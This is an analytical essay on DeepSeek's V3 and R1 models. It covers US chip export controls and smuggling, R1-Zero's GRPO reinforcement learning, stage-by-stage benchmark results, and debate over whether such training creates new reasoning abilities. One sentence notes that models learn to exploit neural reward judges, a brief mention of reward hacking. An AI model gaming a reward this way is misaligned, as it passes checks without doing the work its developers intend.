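Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls backfired. They forced engineers in China to use computing power efficiently, which engineers with unlimited computing power have little reason to do. When China eventually makes its own advanced chips, it will also have these efficient methods.

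DeepSeek's researchers provide some evidence for the first part of this argument, showing that the restrictions clearly influenced V3's design. Zhao and colleagues explain that they avoided one common way of dividing up the training work because the H800's links were too slow for it. They also limited how many machines each token could be sent to. Their network design could support 16,384 GPUs, but they deployed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints".

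That doesn't show that the controls sped up China's progress overall. RAND replies that American labs also pursue efficiency, and that a chip shortage limits the experiments researchers use to find improvements. If scarcity were such an advantage, poorly equipped start-ups would lead the field. RAND also cites DeepSeek's founder, Wenfeng Liang, who called the embargo on high-end chips the company's main constraint.

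The timing also weakens the claim that the controls had failed. High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s before any restrictions, and DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that were legal to export until October 2023. Heim and Huang, in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, argue that effective restrictions began only then, so it was too early to judge them. Heim also co-wrote the RAND commentary, so the two pieces are not independent, but the dates support their argument.

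Amodei also defends the controls, but his reasons are somewhat hard to reconcile with RAND's. He argues that DeepSeek's chip shortage was not much worse than that of American companies and that the controls were not the main reason for its innovations. If he is right, V3 provides little evidence of how a chip shortage affects a company. He expected the controls to matter later, when leading models needed millions of chips, because a million might be physically difficult to smuggle.

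Evidence from 2026 makes that last claim look doubtful. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If each chip and its share of the server use between one and two kilowatts, 1.5 gigawatts is roughly 750,000 to 1.5 million chips. The gigawatt figure comes from SemiAnalysis's own data, as does the firm's 2025 estimate of DeepSeek's fleet.

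In *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published by Unemployment Labs in November 2026, Will DePue looked for traces of the initial random values in the parameters of released models. Six models that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies had released since April matched Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips, while earlier models matched Hopper. DePue reproduced the match for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a physical Blackwell chip. The match identifies the hardware that generated the initial values. The same hardware was probably used for training, but the method can't prove it.

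The RAND commentators had called for stricter enforcement and hadn't claimed that the existing rules stopped every leak, so leaks don't refute their argument. Brookings had pointed out that Chinese companies could use restricted chips in other countries without owning them. The US closed that gap on 16 November 2026. According to Lim (2026), in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*, new rules bar overseas data centres with advanced AI chips from serving companies based in China.

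A shortage of computing power does seem to slow these companies down. Lim mentions reports that DeepSeek cut off long conversations and capped daily use for people who don't pay. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) adds that Moonshot, another Chinese AI company, expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas computing power. That is a forecast, but it supports RAND's view of scarcity more than Brookings'.

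Scarcity may still encourage China to develop its own chips. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping at a meeting in February 2025 that he was less worried about the controls than before. Ren said he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. RAND was sceptical about Huawei's progress, noting that its 2022 AI chip was only 1.2 times as fast as the previous one, while leading manufacturers were tripling performance with each generation.

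## How far DeepSeek-V3-Base made R1 possible

DeepSeek built R1 from V3-Base, as its reports document. V3-Base's efficiency lowered the cost of training R1, but the training would probably have been affordable without it. It is less clear whether R1's results required a base model of this kind. The method needs a base model that already solves some hard problems, but much smaller models can meet that condition.

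### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

R1-Zero, which the R1 team credits jointly to Guo and Peiyi Wang, is the simplest test of what V3-Base could become through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek gave the model no worked examples of reasoning beforehand, because the researchers suspected that human examples would limit the strategies it tried.

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, each training step used 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 answers to each. A program gave equally weighted rewards for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning and answer inside the right markers. To check correctness, it compared mathematics answers with a reference and ran code on test cases. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to judge the reasoning, because models learn to exploit such judges during large-scale training.

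GRPO then turned each reward r into a score relative to its group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose all 16 answers have the right format and four are correct. The correctness rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the correct ones more likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

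DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students. Its average score for a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Majority voting, which takes the most common of several answers from the finished model, raised the score to 86.7%. Some early accounts, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give 71.0% instead of 77.9% and wrongly describe majority voting as a change to the reinforcement learning.

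### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek made R1 in four stages:

1. DeepSeek collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct answers. Human annotators and the V3 chat model rewrote them in a more conversational style, and DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the results.
2. The resulting model went through reinforcement learning similar to R1-Zero's, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
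3. DeepSeek sampled answers from that model and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, partly from V3's own post-training data. It then fine-tuned V3-Base again on the whole set.
4. A second round of reinforcement learning, lasting 1,700 steps, added rewards for helpful and harmless answers in the last 400.

The table shows scores after each stage. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and Codeforces is a programming competition site.

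| Model | AIME 2024 | IFEval | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 46.6% | 1444 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0% | 71.7% | 1534 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0% | 72.0% | 1687 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1% | 78.1% | 1746 |
| R1 (after stage 4) | 79.8% | 83.3% | 2029 |

V3-Base was the starting point for R1-Zero and for both rounds of R1's fine-tuning. R1 was trained on examples of R1-Zero's reasoning but did not reuse its parameters. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study by outside researchers, also describes R1-Zero as V3-Base trained with reinforcement learning and no other post-training.

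R1 scored only about two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, but it improved more in programming and following instructions. In mathematics, at least, R1-Zero already showed most of what V3-Base made possible.

### Whether V3's efficiency made the training affordable

Reinforcement learning of this kind requires the model to generate a great deal of text. R1-Zero produced 512 answers in each of its 10,400 training steps, about 5.3 million in total. DeepSeek limited each answer to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that. Performance and answer length both jumped when the limit doubled.

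If every answer had reached the length limit, the model would have written about 211 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the number in V3's pre-training. Yet the run took 3.8% as many GPU hours as pre-training. Each token took more GPU time because the model had to write it before training on it, and a model writes tokens in sequence but can process existing text in parallel. The run cost about four cents per answer.

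The R1 team reused several of V3's techniques:

- **Expert parallelism.** The system spread the experts over several machines while the model wrote its answers, with extra copies of the busiest experts.
- **Multi-token prediction.** The drafting module was most useful for the longest answers, which can hold up a whole batch. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time, enough for 16 training steps.
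- **DualPipe.** The system used the same scheduling as in pre-training when it updated the model.

V3's small KV cache also helped with such long answers. DeepSeek gives no figures for how much each technique saved in this setting. Some of the saving came from GRPO rather than V3, because GRPO doesn't need the second network that the standard alternative, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains to predict rewards. That network is usually about as large as the model itself.

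A rough comparison suggests that V3's efficiency wasn't essential. If costs rose in proportion to computation per token, the same training on the dense LLaMA-3.1 405B would have cost about $2 million instead of $202,000, which is still well below the cost of pre-training V3.

DeepSeek also ran more than 10,000 steps of similar training on Qwen2.5-32B, a dense model from Alibaba that uses slightly fewer parameters per token than V3, so it had enough compute for reinforcement learning on a dense model too. V3's design let DeepSeek train a much larger and more capable model with a similar amount of computation per token.

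### Trials on other base models

DeepSeek's failed experiments with smaller models are the best evidence that R1 needed a strong base model. Early in the project, the researchers tried a 7-billion-parameter dense model and a 16-billion-parameter MoE model. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models tended to repeat themselves and couldn't use the extra length to reason better.

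DeepSeek then moved to a 32-billion-parameter dense model from the Qwen family, the 230-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model V2, and the 671-billion-parameter V3. All three improved substantially. The R1 team concluded that this kind of training depends heavily on the capacity of the base model.

But the method improved the 32-billion-parameter model and V2, so it can work without V3-Base. Later results also weaken the case for a minimum model size. The table lists AIME 2024 scores after reinforcement learning applied directly to different base models.

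| Base model | Type | Score after training | Trained by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B | Dense | 22.3% | DeepSeek |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Dense | 43.3% | Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Dense | 47.0% | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | MoE, 671B | 77.9% | DeepSeek |

The first result comes from the R1 team and is hard to reconcile with its warning about small models. For comparison, Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of Qwen2-Math-7B scored 7.9%. One possible explanation is that Qwen2-Math specialises in mathematics, while the 7-billion-parameter model that failed, which DeepSeek doesn't name, may have been weaker in the subject.

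Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the second result in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They trained the model with a modified form of GRPO in only 27 hours on eight A100 processors. Before training, the model had scored 16.7% with the same prompt format.

However, Qwen models may be unusually easy to train in this way. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics tests when they gave it only the question, and 23.8% when they added four worked examples. One would expect an ordinary base model to do better with the examples. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pre-trained the model on questions joined to their answers, so that it already resembled a fine-tuned model.

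A base model's pre-training data seems to matter as well as its size. *MiMo* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. After reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model, it outperformed a 32-billion-parameter base model given the same kind of training, in both mathematics and programming. Liu and colleagues also found that extra mathematical pre-training raised the level that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model could reach through reinforcement learning.

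This is probably because GRPO can't learn from a group of answers that are all wrong. If a model has a 15.6% chance of solving a problem, a group of 16 answers will contain at least one correct answer about 93% of the time. That falls to 15% if the model's chance is 1%, and to less than 2% if it is 0.1%. A weak base model will learn nothing from most hard questions, whatever the reason for its weakness.

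None of the smaller models in the table came close to R1-Zero's 77.9%. The comparison with Qwen2.5-32B is the most informative, because DeepSeek trained it and V3-Base for over 10,000 steps with similar settings. V3-Base finished 31 points higher. The two models had different pre-training data, and V3-Base could write longer answers late in training, so size alone may not explain the gap.

The smaller model could reason at nearly that level. When DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage, without reinforcement learning, the model scored 72.6%. It learned the reasoning much better from R1's examples than by trial and error. A strong base model seems to have mattered most for discovering that reasoning.

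### What V3-Base could already do

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, most of R1's reasoning was already present in V3-Base, but the base model contributed less if the training creates new abilities.

Liu and colleagues tested V3-Base on 500 problems from the MATH dataset. Before reinforcement learning, some of its answers already included phrases such as "Wait, I'm overthinking" and attempts to check for errors. DeepSeek had presented a similar phrase as an "aha moment" during R1-Zero's training. The behaviour therefore didn't originate in that training, although it became more common. DeepSeek found that the use of ten words associated with reflection, such as "wait" and "verify", rose five- to sevenfold.

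Liu and colleagues found that self-reflection in R1-Zero's answers to the same problems didn't necessarily go with higher accuracy. They also showed that GRPO can encourage longer answers even when the extra length doesn't improve them. It divides each answer's effect on training by the number of tokens, so a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token of a wrong answer of 1,000. This may explain some of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers.

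A broader test measures how many problems a model can solve given many attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied it to Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and to Llama-3.1-8B. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of up to 1,024 answers was correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

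In one of their experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After training, the model was almost three times as accurate on its first attempt but could solve slightly fewer problems overall. On AIME 2024, a trained version of the same base model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, while the untrained model solved those 19 and four more.

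Lucky guesses could inflate such results, since AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000. To check, the researchers removed easily guessed problems and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest remaining ones. For five of the six problems they could judge, the base model produced at least one valid solution. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though the sample is small.

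Yue and colleagues' conclusion that the base model sets the limit on this kind of training is too strong for R1-Zero. They didn't test V3-Base, they trained for hundreds of steps rather than R1-Zero's 10,400, and they left open whether much longer training would change the result. Their data doesn't always show the narrowing, either. On MATH500, an easier test, the model solved 97.2% of problems within 256 attempts after 150 steps, up from 96.2% before training.

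Studies from 2026 still disagree. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving simple skills until the model can combine them. For example, if a problem needs ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it will complete all ten about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will solve the problem about 60% of the time, using skills it already had.

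*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard training has trouble going beyond the base model, because the hardest problems produce no correct answers to reward. It argues that a curriculum, a planned progression of training problems, can overcome this. By contrast, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examines how training with automatically checked rewards can lose solutions the base model already had. Its experiments, including a study of 3,000 prompts, find this risk in problems the base model solves only occasionally, since there is little to lose on problems it never solves.

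V3-Base averaged 15.6% on AIME with one attempt per problem. It could have reached that score by solving about five problems every time and the rest never, or by having a small chance on almost all of them. In the first case, R1-Zero learned to solve many problems that V3-Base couldn't, while in the second it mostly became more reliable. V3-Base's score with many attempts per problem would help distinguish these cases, but that figure is missing.

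DeepSeek's researchers lean towards the second interpretation. They write that pre-trained models "inherently possess substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks". They also explain that V3-Base was trained on a large amount of mathematical reasoning and code, which let it produce plausible solutions that reinforcement learning could select and improve.

### OpenAI-written text in the training data

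The R1 team states that V3-Base's pre-training data consisted only of ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. But it acknowledges that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek adds that it didn't intentionally include synthetic OpenAI data in the final phase of pre-training.

The claim that R1-Zero learned to reason without worked examples applies only to post-training. V3-Base's pretraining data probably included many such examples, written by people and by AI models. DeepSeek doesn't estimate how much of that data OpenAI's models generated, so the effect of their output on R1 is unknown.

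V3-Base can't have learned from the published answers of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, because its training data ended in July 2024 and o1 came out in September. It could have learned only from those of earlier models. The R1 team also tested Qwen2-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba released in August 2024, before o1. Its improvement suggests that a model can develop longer reasoning without having seen o1's answers, although Qwen2-Math-7B may have been trained on text from older OpenAI models.

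The web data could also have contained the AIME 2024 problems. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a sequence of ten words or symbols with the test questions or solutions, including about six million mathematics documents. DeepSeek acknowledges that this filter doesn't catch paraphrases. R1's score of 75% on AIME 2025, which took place after R1 was trained, is better evidence that its ability didn't come mainly from memorisation.

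### R1's outputs in the V3 chat model

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes fine-tuning the V3 chat model on reasoning data from "an internal DeepSeek-R1 model". This can look circular, because DeepSeek built R1 from V3. The order of events resolves the problem:

1. DeepSeek pre-trained V3-Base.
2. An internal R1-series model generated reasoning data. DeepSeek doesn't identify that model's base.
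3. DeepSeek used the data to turn V3-Base into the V3 chat model, which it released in December 2024.
4. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Its training started from V3-Base, but used the V3 chat model to rewrite examples and judge some answers.

Fine-tuning produces a new set of parameters and leaves the base model unchanged. R1's outputs therefore shaped the V3 chat model but not V3-Base, so R1-Zero, which started from V3-Base, inherited nothing from the R1 series. The post-trained models did form a loop, since an early R1 model helped train V3's chat model, which then helped produce training data for the final R1.

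DeepSeek wanted to transfer R1's reasoning to the chat model without making its answers too long, so it first trained specialist models for areas such as mathematics and programming. These learned from both ordinary answers and R1's, and DeepSeek then selected their best outputs as training data for V3. In a test on an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, data from these specialists raised the MATH-500 score from 74.6% to 83.2% but nearly doubled the average answer length, from 769 to 1,510 tokens.

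The V3 chat model is therefore a poor baseline for measuring what reinforcement learning added to R1, because its 39.2% on AIME 2024 includes some benefit from the R1 series. V3-Base's 15.6% avoids that problem but probably understates what the base model knew. Liu and colleagues found that V3-Base often continued a question instead of answering it unless the prompt had a suitable format, so some of R1-Zero's early improvement may have come from learning to answer in the expected form.
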